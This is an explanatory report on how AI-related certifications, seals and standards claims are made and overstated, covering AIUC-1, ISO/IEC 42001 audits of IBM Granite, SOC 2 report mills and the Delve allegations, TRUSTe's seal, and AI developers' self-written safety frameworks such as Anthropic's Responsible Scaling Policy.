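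The argument is weaker for AIUC because, according to Mindgard, it is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs and prices the policies, while a licensed carrier issues them and pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on the carrier's losses. Suppose a policy costs $100,000 a year and AIUC's commission is 15%. If the insured agent causes a $5 million loss, the carrier pays for it. AIUC might lose some of its $15,000 and, after several such claims, the carrier's business. AIUC still has a reason to turn away dangerous agents, but a weaker one than a company that pays its own claims.

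Zeltser and Mindgard criticise the incentives, but neither describes a certificate that AIUC should have refused. The conflict of interest is a reason to examine the evidence behind a certificate, but it does not prove that the tests were lax. AIUC told the FSB that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and warned that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence".

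BSI's role is also narrower than its name suggests. On its web page for the *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI offers to audit a client's operational controls against "the scheme requirements". It does not say that it approved those requirements, and they are not a British Standard. BSI also advertises that it is "triple accredited", but this refers to certification to ISO/IEC 42001. For AIUC-1, BSI is accredited by AIUC, and no outside accreditation body is involved. The page describes both kinds of accreditation accurately, but they are easy to confuse. For example, an unaffiliated wiki entry, also called *AIUC-1*, names ANAB as the accreditation regime for AIUC-1. ANAB is a US accreditation body that has accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001.

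BSI goes further, saying that certification helps organisations demonstrate that their agents "are safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". AIUC's submission to the FSB is much more careful. It says that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a customer has configured and controlled the system properly. When a bank connects a certified agent to its payment system, the certifier may never have seen the resulting system.

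Certificate holders can also widen the claim. The headline of Bramwell (2026), *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, attributes the certification to a company, which described itself as the first "agentic financial operations platform" to be certified. But a certificate covers "a specific AI system or product", according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, another vendor. Zeltser also objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", which lets the vendor set the boundary around its own tools and data flows. AIUC has since proposed a definition to the FSB and publishes guidance on scoping, but a buyer still needs to know which product the vendor submitted.

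AIUC's partnership with the AICPA may blur these distinctions further. Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners promise the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Calling the package a "certification" uses one word for both an accountant's opinion and a certificate. "Comprehensive" is also hard to support, because AIUC itself advises banks to check each use for themselves.

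Other companies are trying to write standards together. *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* (Dawson, 2026) describes the Appia Foundation, whose founding members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Mastercard, Siemens and Dawson's own company, an AI insurer. No single firm would own the resulting standards, but a group of large companies could still neglect the interests of smaller competitors and the public.

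### Internet-Drafts for AI agents

Some authors have used the IETF's name instead of setting up their own scheme. The number of individually written Internet-Drafts about AI agents surged in 2025 and 2026. They covered matters such as how agents should identify themselves, find one another and communicate. An Internet-Draft is a normal way to start a serious specification, but it has no formal status.

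The draft for Pilot Protocol, a proposed network for AI agents, includes an accurate notice that it does not carry IETF consensus. A promotional article, however, described the draft as being under formal review. Posting a draft does not start a formal review, so a reader who saw only the article would get the wrong impression of the draft's status.

Readers can quickly check whether an IETF working group has adopted a draft by looking at its filename, which normally begins with "draft-ietf-" if it has. An individual submission usually has an author's surname in place of "ietf". Adoption means only that the group has agreed to work on the text.

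IETF participants have also discussed on a mailing list how to handle submissions written by AI. A language model can produce a draft with the right headings, terminology and legal notices in minutes, while a reviewer may need hours to find out whether the design works. A professional-looking draft is therefore now very weak evidence that anyone has thought the proposal through. Using AI is not a sign of a bad proposal, however, and it may help engineers who write poor English.

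### Seals and certificates from nonprofits

Nonprofits can also claim more authority for their documents than the documents have. The Responsible AI Usage Foundation's DAIU 1.0 is a scheme for describing the origin of a piece of work and AI's level of involvement in it. The foundation's *Versioning and governance* calls DAIU 1.0 "the first stable version of the standard". A few lines later, it says that the foundation "maintains this specification" and welcomes feedback from adopters such as universities and companies. "Specification" is the better word, because the foundation decides what goes into the text and inviting feedback doesn't give adopters a vote.

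Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that launched in January 2024, certifies generative AI models whose developers do not train on copyrighted work without a licence. It wrote the criteria and decides whether a developer meets them after reviewing the developer's written account of its training data. It calls its original certificate "Licensed Model", which describes the requirement well, but the organisation's own name is broader. A customer who sees "Fairly Trained" might think the certificate covers privacy or the pay of the workers who label data. A check of copyright licences would not assess either, or show whether the model is safe to use.

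ABC and AAM, which audit newspaper and magazine circulation, have announced an "ethical AI certification" that they say will help organisations demonstrate "responsible AI practices". "Ethical AI" sounds like a judgement of the AI system, while "responsible AI practices" refers to how a publisher behaves. Neither phrase states a requirement that an outsider could check, so the label's meaning depends entirely on the criteria behind it. If the auditors had examined a publisher's AI disclosure policy, for example, "certified for its AI disclosure policy" would tell readers much more.

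The most accurate wording is in IEEE's *Certificate of Recognition* for individual assessors. IEEE is a large professional association of engineers that also publishes standards. The certificate authorises the holder, for two years, to carry out "profiling and assessment in accordance with the IEEE CertifAIEd Scheme". The wording is accurate because it limits the authorisation to specific work under a named scheme for a fixed period, and does not claim that any AI system is ethical or safe. If the holder's employer advertised its chatbot as "IEEE certified" because of this certificate, that would be a serious overclaim, but IEEE's wording would not be at fault.

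### What separates the sound cases from the overclaims

These examples are illustrative, so they can't show how common overclaims are, but they suggest that an organisation's type is a poor guide to whether it will overclaim. AIUC described its document accurately to the FSB despite its strong commercial interests, while a nonprofit foundation whose governance notes mention no certificates for sale still called its document a standard.

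The sound statements name the document's author and claim only what someone has checked. Most of the overclaims appear when someone else, such as an auditor looking for clients or a vendor announcing its certificate, repeats the statement for a different audience. For AIUC-1, an accurate announcement might read, "AIUC has certified our customer-service agent against its own requirements, July 2026 edition, after an outside audit and tests by AIUC." Some vendors will find this less impressive than a badge, but buyers who read it will know whom to ask for the test results.

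## How certification works and where it fails

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, has become popular with AI companies since the standard came out in December 2023. Certifiers use a much older procedure for it, the same one they use for ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. When everyone follows the procedure, a buyer can find out who examined a company, what they looked at and who supervises the examiners.

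### From the first audit to renewal

IBM holds an ISO 42001 certificate that covers Granite, its family of open-source language models. Gauthier and Leist, who both work for IBM, write in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the certification company Schellman conducted the audit. The process took less than three months and turned up no "non-conformities", meaning failures to meet a requirement of the standard.

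A company has to build its management system before anyone can audit it. Among other things, ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to write policies, assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, and audit itself. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, on matters such as data management and the life cycle of AI systems. The company records which controls it applies and must justify any it leaves out. Two companies with identical-looking certificates may therefore apply different controls, so a buyer comparing them also needs their lists of controls.

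Sigman (2025) explains in *ISO 42001* that the external audit has two stages. As a manager at the certifier Schellman, he describes the process from the certifier's side. In the first stage, which typically takes one or two days, the auditor reads the policies and other documents and judges whether the company is ready for a full audit. The second stage takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope. The auditor interviews staff, watches how they work and collects evidence that the company does what its documents describe. Once the company has dealt with any non-conformities, the certifier issues a certificate that is valid for three years.

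The certifier returns for a surveillance audit in the second year and again in the third. These visits are shorter and cover only a sample of the controls. To keep its certificate after that, the company needs a full recertification audit. A developer that releases a model every two months will release about six between visits, so a certified company can release a model that no auditor has asked about. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the developer should apply the same procedures to every new model, and the auditor can check whether it did so for some of them.

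Certifiers have supervisors too. To become accredited, a certifier must let an accreditation body watch it conduct an audit and review its procedures, its methods and the competence of its staff. According to Sigman, the accreditation body repeats the process every year. For IBM's certificate, the chain looks like this:

| Organisation | Role | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Schellman | Certification body | IBM's management system for Granite |
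| ANAB | US accreditation body, which accredited Schellman for ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024 | Schellman's competence and procedures |
| Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI) | International authority on accreditation | The framework under which accreditation bodies work |

Global ACI, whose members include accreditation bodies from around the world, has taken over the work of two older organisations, including the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). Neither Global ACI nor ANAB examines IBM. An ANAB assessor might observe one of Schellman's audits, but only to judge the auditor.

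Buyers can look up an accredited certificate in CertSearch, a database that combines records from accreditation bodies and certifiers. ISO also suggests contacting the certifier or the accreditation body directly, which is worth doing if the certificate is not in the database.

### What an auditor can say about a model

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI. The standard requires a company to plan how it will test its systems, but the company chooses the tests and the pass marks.

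Suppose two developers test whether their models will explain how to make a nerve agent. The first releases a model only if it refuses at least 99.9% of the time, and the second accepts 95%. Both document their threshold and the reasons for it, run the test before each release and keep the results. An auditor could properly certify both, although the second developer's model may give dangerous answers 50 times as often. A good auditor might question the reasons for the lower threshold, but the standard sets no minimum refusal rate.

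The certificate still has some value for safety. A developer that keeps no record of its tests, or has nobody responsible for acting on them, is more likely to release a dangerous model by accident, and an auditor can find these gaps. Buyers should treat the certificate as evidence that the company has a working process, and ask separately for the test results.

### Naming the wrong certifier

ISO does not certify anyone, although some companies describe themselves as "ISO certified" or "certified by ISO". It also forbids anyone to use its logo in connection with certification, so a company that wants a logo on its trust page has to ask the certifier for one. An accurate claim names the standard, the edition and the certifier, as in "Schellman has certified our AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001:2023".

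This correction matters even if the company has a valid certificate, because "certified by ISO" leaves out the certifier's name, which a buyer needs to check the accreditation. It also gives a small, unaccredited certifier the reputation of an international organisation.

Complaints about a false claim should go first to the certifier that issued the certificate. If that is impossible, for example because there is no certifier, the person complaining can write to ISO. ISO promises a reply within 14 days and offers to help the parties communicate, but it does not guarantee a resolution. Complaints about false claims of *accredited* certification go to the IAF's secretariat. ISO has the most power over the use of its logo, which is a registered trademark, so a company that writes "ISO certified" in a sentence takes a smaller risk than one that copies the logo.

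### Documents with nothing to certify

Like ISO's Technical Reports, some better-known documents contain no requirements that an auditor could certify a company against. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, is a full International Standard, but it contains only guidance. Its scope states that any offer or claim of certification would be "a misrepresentation of the intent and purpose and a misuse" of the document. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, reproduces this wording along with the accreditation bodies' response. At a meeting in Shanghai in November 2010, the IAF resolved that there would be no accredited certification to ISO 26000. It strongly urged certifiers not to offer certificates and asked them to report any misuse to ISO.

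The IAF could do no more, because it influences certifiers through accreditation, and an unaccredited firm can sell whatever certificates it likes. ISO does not control certifiers either. A buyer who sees "ISO 26000 certified" can still reject the claim without investigating the company, because ISO 26000 itself rules out certification.

AI guidance documents are also easy to mistake for certifiable standards. ISO/IEC 23894, for example, gives guidance on managing AI risks. Its subject is close to that of ISO/IEC 42001, which companies can be certified to, and its number looks just as official, but it offers no certification.

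The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a less clear-cut case. This voluntary framework describes what good risk management should achieve, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. Sigman considers it the closest match to ISO/IEC 42001, but notes that it lacks an internationally accepted certification. A consultant could turn the framework into a checklist and assess a client against it. This might be useful work, but the certificate would only show that the client met that consultant's checklist, and another consultant could write an easier one. "NIST certified" would therefore be wrong about both who did the checking and what they checked against. A company that says "We organise our risk management around the NIST AI RMF" is making an ordinary self-declaration, which is reasonable if true.

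### A certificate for an unfinished standard

Sigman also recalls an organisation that claimed to hold the world's first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final text was officially published. He thinks the claim misrepresented what accredited certification means and caused much confusion. He does not name the organisation, so readers cannot check his account or hear the organisation's side. Schellman also has an interest here, because it sells accredited certification and, according to IBM's announcement, was the first certifier that ANAB recognised for the standard.

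The timing of the claim is a more basic problem than accreditation, which is the lesson Sigman draws from the episode. The early claimant could at best have met the requirements of a draft. "An outside firm assessed us against the draft of ISO/IEC 42001" would have been accurate and still somewhat impressive.

Accreditation always lags behind a new standard, because accreditation bodies need time to set up a programme and then to watch certifiers at work. ISO published the standard in December 2023 and ANAB approved its first certifier in 2024, so for a while no company could get an ANAB-accredited certificate, however good its management system was. A careful certifier could still have done an honest audit in that period, but its client should have called the certificate unaccredited, or at least not used the word "accredited", and ideally should have replaced it with an accredited one later.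 Companies that want to claim they were first have little patience for this, and nobody audits that claim.

### What IBM's certificate covers

IBM's announcement correctly describes the scope as an accredited certification "for the AI Management System (AIMS) of IBM Granite", and it names both the edition and the certifier, which many companies don't do. In the same announcement, however, an IBM vice president says that Granite is "the first open model family to meet that bar". A model family cannot meet the requirements, because they apply to the people and procedures that produce it. Gauthier and Leist also write that the certification "applies to IBM Granite language models", which could mean either that the models are certified or that the system for managing them is.

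Others ignored the distinction between certifying a management system and certifying a product. Nemko Digital's *IBM Granite 4.0* (2025) calls the models the first open-source language models in the world to achieve ISO/IEC 42001 certification. It adds that their "pre-certified compliance status" lets banks deploy applications such as fraud detection faster. A comparison table gives Granite a "Yes" for alignment with the standard and OpenAI's GPT-4 a "No", as though this were a technical feature like the length of text a model can handle. Nemko is a testing and certification company with more than 90 years of experience, so it almost certainly knows the difference. It is also IBM's partner and used the article to sell its advisory services.

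The difference matters for Granite because anyone can download and change the models. A hospital might retrain Granite on its own records and remove some of the safeguards. IBM's management system would not cover these changes, and Schellman would not know about them. Nemko tells its readers that they still need their own governance, but a hospital manager who has read that the models are certified may well assume that most of that work is done.

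None of this suggests that IBM's certificate is unsound, but a journalist who read only the partner's article would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

### The market for quick SOC 2 reports

In all of these cases, except perhaps the premature one, someone may have done a proper audit that someone else described badly. It is worse when a perfectly worded claim is based on hardly any audit.

The risk is easiest to see in SOC 2, the accountants' report on an organisation's controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls at one point in time. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. Only a licensed accounting firm can issue either. Journal of Accountancy's February 2026 article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reports that dozens of software vendors have entered this market. Their tools can save work, for example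 by collecting evidence directly from a client's systems instead of screenshots the accountant once had to request. But some vendors promise "compliance", a term that SOC 2 examinations never use, within weeks or even hours. These vendors refer clients to networks of accounting firms willing to work at that speed.

Several accountants told the journal that this was lowering quality. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said of some firms that "you can compare any five of their reports" and find that only the logo differs. The article does not name these firms, and the accountants it quotes compete with them.

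The reports are confidential and written for people who understand the system being examined, so the general public sees only a badge. Even the intended readers often do not open the reports.

### The allegations against Delve

A month later, an anonymous writer made similar accusations against Delve, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023 that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and other evidence of compliance. Delve had raised $32 million in July 2025, and its customers included well-known AI start-ups such as Lovable. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the company of faking compliance for hundreds of customers. The writer claims to work for a former client and to have investigated the company with people from other clients.

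The accusations rest on two kinds of evidence. The first is the writer's own experience as a customer. Delve allegedly supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that had not taken place, ten standard risks for every client and a finished trust page at the first login, before the client had done any work. The page listed a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, although the client had never had one. Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped the price to $6,000, with ISO/IEC 27001 and a penetration test included, when the client mentioned a competitor.

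The second is a spreadsheet with links to clients' reports, which had been open to anyone with the address. DeepDelver counted 575 files, 494 of them SOC 2 reports and 81 ISO/IEC 27001 forms. The same sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the SOC 2 reports, in the section meant to describe the individual client. Some reports already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions while the spaces for the client's signature and description were still blank.

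The 259 Type II reports also shared some unlikely claims. According to every report, the auditor could not test the client's response to security incidents "because there no security incidents reported", with the same missing verb. Every client was also said to have had no significant change in people, roles or responsibilities during the whole period, and to have lost no customers. Suppose that 95% of companies have no significant staff changes in three months, which is generous for start-ups. If the companies are independent of one another, the chance that all 259 would have none is 0.95²⁵⁹, or about 1 in 590,000. At 99%, the chance would still be only about 7%.

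Delve denied the allegations from the start. When an anonymous email about the spreadsheet went to its clients in December 2025, its chief executive replied that the claims were false and that the clients' audit reports remained valid. After the article came out, the company said that it did not issue reports and that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve described the allegedly fake evidence as standard templates and said that customers could choose their own auditors. Inc. reports that Delve also attributed the similarity of the reports to industry-standard templates.

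The leak does not seem to be in dispute. The chief executive's email, which DeepDelver quotes, confirms that the spreadsheet was publicly visible and contained links to "draft audit reports". Starting a report from a template is sensible, and an auditor could have replaced the standard conclusions in these drafts after examining the evidence. Templates explain identical descriptions of common software quite well, but they are a poor explanation for identical findings about what happened at 259 clients, unless the auditors later rewrote those findings. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors simply signed. Settling this would require comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers.

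DeepDelver also admits that the writer's own company knew the policies it adopted were inaccurate, sent them to customers anyway and "kept our mouths shut" when Delve's software gave false answers to a customer's security questionnaire. The writer adds that quite a few customers never opened the report. In such a deal, the seller and the buyer may both be content with a report that neither has read, at least until something goes wrong.

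### What others have done about Delve

Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, asked the company to leave. Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that its chief executive, Garry Tan, cited a breakdown of trust. An investor can lose trust in a company for many reasons and does not need to prove any of them, so the decision is weak evidence about the reports. In a statement on 4 April, Delve said that "ongoing cybersecurity and forensics investigations" had prevented it from commenting earlier, according to Infinity Compliance. Several clients, including Lovable, announced moves to competitors.

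DeepDelver says two audit firms handled nearly all of Delve's recent clients. One of them, Accorp, has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the business blog Development Corporate. If Accorp never worked with Delve's clients, a central part of the allegations is wrong. But the denial is compatible with both sides' accounts if Accorp did work with those clients and simply regards itself as independent of Delve.

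The case reached a federal court in Texas within weeks, through an attack on a Delve customer. In late March, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that many AI applications use. Among those affected was Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers. Two people then sued Mercor, the company behind LiteLLM and Delve in a proposed class action, *White and Beltran v. Mercor*. Mercor was not a Delve customer, but LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO/IEC 27001 certificate through Delve. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), the plaintiffs claim that these were shams that gave companies like Mercor false confidence.

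No court had ruled on the complaint's allegations when ComplianceHub.Wiki published its account. The plaintiffs cite at least 494 fabricated reports, the same number that DeepDelver found in the leak, so their figure is probably not independent evidence. They also treat LiteLLM's decision to seek recertification through another vendor as an implicit admission that Delve's work was inadequate, but a company might do that simply to reassure its customers. Even a thorough audit of LiteLLM might not have stopped this attack.

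The accounting profession has responded without naming Delve. The AICPA, the accountants' institute that governs SOC 2, runs a peer review programme in which accountants inspect one another's firms. According to *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026), the AICPA told reviewers in May that one SOC 2 file is often too few to reveal the problem. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable, reviewers should compare the reports from several engagements, often about five. The AICPA calls engagements with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests "nonconforming", meaning they do not meet professional standards. From June, its staff planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews at firms that do SOC 2 work.

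Peer review is a sensible check, close to the one O'Brien proposed, but it applies to accounting firms and not to the software companies that send them clients. It can also come late. Lema, a software vendor, points out that a new firm's first review is normally due 18 months after it enrols in the programme, while clients may take enrolment itself as a sign of quality. A firm that signs ten reports a week could issue about 780 before its first review.

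Chio (2026) notes in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the allegations were still unproven in May 2026. Chio runs a company that helps businesses assess their suppliers, so he benefits from doubts about SOC 2. He adds that at least one listed company had reportedly advertised its "SOC 2 Type II audited" status in filings to the US securities regulator, based on a Delve report. The introduction to his article calls Delve a "SOC 2 auditor", a role that Delve says it does not perform. A customer looking at a badge will probably make the same mistake as this specialist publication.

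### Why a paid seal can attract worse sellers

Sellers usually pay for their own certificates, which can tempt certifiers to be lenient. Lax certification will also appeal most to the least deserving sellers, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Suppose a seal costs $6,000. A well-known, trusted seller would gain only $4,000 in extra profit from displaying it. An unknown seller with poor security would gain $20,000, because the seal removes customers' main reason for staying away. If the certifier requires little more than the fee, only the unknown seller buys the seal. A customer who treats it as a sign of quality will then choose the worse seller.

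A strict certifier changes the result. If the unknown seller must first spend $30,000 on fixing its security, the seal is no longer worth the money, and the seller will go without it unless it has some other reason to improve. An equally unknown seller with good security has nothing to fix and still gains from the seal. Both pay the same fee, but the seal is informative because passing costs more in total for a seller with bad security.

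The economist Benjamin Edelman looked for this effect in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2006). TRUSTe, then a nonprofit, sold privacy seals to websites. Edelman compared its list of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically tested whether sites distributed unwanted software or spammed people who gave them their email address. His data covered about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

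Of every 1,000 certified sites, 54 were untrustworthy, compared with 25 of every 1,000 uncertified sites. The odds that a site was untrustworthy were 5.4 to 94.6 with the seal and 2.5 to 97.5 without it, a ratio of about 2.2. An untrustworthy site was therefore about 2.2 times as likely to carry the seal as a trustworthy one. A cautious visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have treated the seal as a warning, but only a mild one, since almost 95% of certified sites were fine.

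One reasonable objection to the comparison is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices, and a site can follow its privacy policy while offering terrible software. Sites that collect personal data are also more likely to want a privacy seal and to be able to send spam. Edelman partly addressed this by repeating the analysis for complex commercial sites only, and the difference remained. He also found that sites certified by BBBOnLine, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly *more* trustworthy than sites without it, as one would expect if strict checks keep bad sellers away. The study cannot show how much of TRUSTe's result came from bad sites seeking the seal and how much from sites that became worse once they had it.

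Nobody has published a similar comparison for ISO/IEC 42001. The TRUSTe figures should not be applied to it, because a two-stage audit by an accredited certifier is much harder to pass than a lax seal scheme. The SOC 2 market that the *Journal of Accountancy* describes is closer to the example, because a client in a hurry can look for the firm that asks the fewest questions.

TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also objected that TRUSTe had let clients go on describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its reviews and its status.

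According to the FTC, TRUSTe deceived visitors by claiming to have carried out annual reviews of websites that it had not reviewed. The FTC did not allege that the websites had violated anyone's privacy, and some might have passed a review easily. Visitors could not tell that a review had been skipped, because the seal looks the same either way. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same weakness during its three-year term, so a buyer who receives one from 2024 should ask for the date and result of the latest surveillance audit.

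## AI developers' own safety frameworks and their claims to follow them

The largest AI developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, and many of their main safety claims are that they follow them. These frameworks have no outside body responsible for checking, whereas a certificate names one, even if that body checked badly.

### Company documents called standards

Most large developers avoid the word "standard" in the titles of their safety frameworks. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework and Meta a Frontier AI Framework. Microsoft has a frontier framework too, but it calls its older and broader rules for its product teams the Responsible AI Standard.

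Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy and has called parts of it "standards". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined "AI Safety Level Standards (ASL Standards)" as sets of technical and operational measures. For instance, the ASL-3 Security Standard covered protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

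Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, uses more modest wording. The company calls the policy its "voluntary framework" and writes "ASL-3 protections", while "ASL-3 Security Standard" appears only in the change log. The levels no longer set out what future models will need and describe only the protections Anthropic already has in place.

Inside a company, this use of "standard" is ordinary. A Microsoft engineer who hears that a product must meet the Responsible AI Standard knows who wrote it. Customers are also unlikely to be misled by "Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard". Leaving out the company's name could mislead them, for example if a small supplier advertises an app as "built to the Responsible AI Standard".

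The name "ASL-3" is easy to misread because it doesn't mention Anthropic. The company modelled its levels loosely on biosafety levels, which US health agencies define and laboratories around the world use. Someone who knows that a BSL-3 laboratory meets a government specification could reasonably assume that an ASL-3 model does too.

### "Industry standard" and "aligned with"

The term "industry standard" is premature for frontier safety because developers have not settled on similar rules. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave the security measures in 12 developers' frameworks scores ranging from 0% to 74%. Amazon scored highest, partly because it named outside specifications that a customer can look up, such as FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for encryption modules. xAI, which scored 0%, wrote that it had "implemented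 appropriate information security standards" without naming any.

An industry standard can also fall while everyone continues to meet it. Some frameworks let a developer consider competitors' behaviour when deciding which safeguards it needs. Suppose three developers all require strong protection against theft, and one relaxes its rules. The other two can then argue that keeping their own rules strict would do little to reduce the overall risk, and relax them as well. All three could still say they were in line with the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, has defended such clauses by pointing out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. That may be true, but when safeguards can depend on what competitors do, there is reason to avoid "industry standard" as a description of safety.

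"Aligned with" usually refers to a real outside document, but it leaves the relationship vague. The company may have borrowed some ideas, compared itself with every requirement, or hired someone else to make that comparison. In October 2024 Anthropic published plans for its ASL-3 safeguards that included a "risk-based approach aligned with ISO 27001 standard". The plans are still on the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026), where the company calls them non-binding. The phrase is fair there, since it describes only how the company would choose its security measures. If a sales team shortened it to "ISO 27001 aligned", readers would probably think the whole security programme met the standard.

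### One company in every role

When a certifier audits a company against ISO/IEC 42001, several organisations share the work, but a company that writes its own framework does nearly all of it itself. The table compares the two arrangements, using Anthropic's current policy as the example of a self-written framework because it is unusually clear about who decides.

| Step | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Anthropic's policy |
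|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Experts and national standards bodies | Anthropic |
| Interpreting them | The certifier's auditors | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Judging whether the company met them | The certifier | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Amending them | National standards bodies, by vote | Anthropic's board, on a proposal from the same two people |

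Anthropic has promised a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers "highly capable" models and the public version leaves out important information. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since the February 2026 rewrite, in April and July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Because the company writes the definition and decides whether a model meets it, the company also determines whether the outside review is compulsory.

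Anthropic has some checks on its claims to follow its safety policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's board, can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports, and staff can report breaches anonymously. An outside firm also reviews compliance about once a year, but it checks only whether the company followed the policy's procedures, not whether its decisions were good. For example, the firm could confirm that the chief executive received the right report before approving a model, without assessing whether the approval was wise.

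OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Stelling and colleagues quote this line from its framework: "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". A committee of OpenAI's board can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Developers have a practical reason to write their own safety frameworks and judge their own compliance, because no established outside body has had the access and expertise to do it for them. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Until that happens, a developer's claim to follow its policy is a self-declaration of compliance with rules the developer can change.

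### How amendments change what compliance means

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to stop. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

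Anthropic argued that the standard did not need to cover these people. Its concern about chemical and biological weapons was that large numbers of users could get access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that few employees would be able to steal a model. These reasons are plausible, and the timing doesn't prove that the company changed the rule because it could not meet it. But from 14 May, "meets the ASL-3 Security Standard" was a weaker claim than it had been the day before, and only readers of the change log would have known.

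The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Some of the goals for improving safety are explicitly "not hard commitments".

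Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found lists of required safeguards for future models too rigid. It kept some conditional promises, such as to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

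The argument is reasonable, but any developer could use it, including one that just found its old promises burdensome. More fundamentally, Anthropic could accurately have said "we follow our Responsible Scaling Policy" both before and after the rewrite, even though the policy had changed a great deal.

Anthropic explained the change at length, but Stelling and colleagues also found changes for which xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear reason. In February 2025 xAI wrote that it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in August it changed this to "we may notify". Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". In both cases, the new wording makes it harder to show that the company has broken its rules.

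Weaker promises do not always lead to weaker conduct. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause came less than a year after Anthropic dropped its broader commitment to pause.

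### Scoring what the frameworks promise

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI published an evaluation of what the 12 frameworks commit the companies to do. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, and 50% if it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

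The criteria fall into four areas that count equally towards the overall score. Anthropic, for example, scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which average to 34%. The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best existing wording on every criterion.

| Area | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best wording combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
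| Treating risks | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, just ahead of OpenAI's 33%, and Cohere had the lowest. The large gap in governance is the least excusable, because companies could fill much of it by copying banks or one another.

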